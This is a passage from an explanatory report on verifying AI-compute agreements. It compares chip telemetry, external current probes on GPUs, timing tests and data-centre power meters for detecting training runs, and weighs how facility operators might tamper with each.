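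| Equipment to install | None | A probe on each GPU, in the published tests | None |
| Evidence | Power, memory use, data transfer and other readings | Rapid changes in current | Delays and correct answers |
| Can it recognise training? | Yes, if the readings are genuine | Yes, in tests on one GPU | No |
| How the operator could mislead it | False or substituted readings | Tampering with the probe, or a corrupt reference | Answers from another GPU |

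The first condition is that the probe measures what it is supposed to measure. Kimpson's probe covered the auxiliary supply but missed the current that the GPU drew through its slot on the circuit board. The gap made little difference in a laboratory, where nobody was trying to exploit it. In the field, inspectors would have to confirm that the probe covered every power connection and stayed on the right cable. Both tests of current probes assumed that the operator could not touch the instrument.

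Protecting a probe is still easier than protecting a sensor inside the GPU, since a probe does not have to run AI workloads at full speed or shed hundreds of watts of heat. The verifier can build the probe, enclose it and replace it if someone finds a flaw. It may be enough for the probe to show signs of tampering, since inspectors have to visit the site anyway.

The probe's readings also have to reach the verifier through the same kind of authenticated channel as a chip's telemetry, but the key would now be in a device that the verifier supplied. The amount of data is a new complication. Kimpson's equipment produced about 200,000 readings, or 0.4 megabytes, a second. For 10,000 GPUs, that would be 4 gigabytes a second, thousands of times as much as Nvidia's nine counters would produce. Processing the readings beside the probe and sending only a summary or a verdict would be more practical.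 But the classifier would then be on the operator's premises again, and the verifier would have to keep the operator from replacing it.

Operators have a reason to prefer local processing too. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical emissions to recover the structure and weights of AI models, so detailed recordings of current might reveal more than the verifier needs to know. Operators would also worry about what else the device could do, as the Soviet Union did about American seismometers. Baker and colleagues propose simple, open designs that both sides have examined, scans of the finished devices, and physical limits on how much data they can send out. They also propose having the operator's staff accompany inspectors and using cameras to detect tampering with the equipment.

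The timing tests need none of this equipment and can run remotely. But they are reliable only if the operator has no faster or undeclared hardware, which is hard to establish without some inspection of the site.

### From one GPU to a data centre

Both current-probe studies used a single H200 and a measuring set-up from the same company, Amodo Design. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore cannot say how well their detector would work on another GPU design. Kimpson ran only one small model, with 168 million parameters, while a commercial service may run dozens of models under changing demand. The detector's reference would have to cover all of that work, and nobody has measured how much the number of false alarms would grow as a result. Kimpson's disguises also did not adapt to the detector, whereas a determined operator's would.

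Frontier training may be easier to recognise because it uses thousands of GPUs. They calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the whole cluster's power rises and falls with each cycle. A single GPU has no others to exchange results with, and Kimpson and colleagues found that training on one A100 made its power vary by only a few watts around 370. They consider a single card a poor guide to what a facility's power meter would record.

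In their simulations of a data centre, a meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With such a meter, they detected at least 96% of five-minute periods of undisguised training, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A few such meters would be much easier to install and inspect than a probe on every GPU. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise accounting might need a sensor for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

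A shared meter creates difficulties that the single-GPU tests did not have. It measures the combined power of every job behind it, and some of those jobs may be training runs that the agreement permits. Ordinary work, such as processing a large batch of documents, can also have a regular rhythm. Batteries and other equipment that data centres install to steady their demand on the grid could smooth the signal away before it reaches the meter. The verifier could put the meter between that equipment and the GPUs, but if the equipment is inside the racks, the sensors have to go there too.

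The simulated training follows published descriptions of real data centres, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against measurements. They plan to record training on several GPUs with an external meter but do not yet have the hardware to do so.
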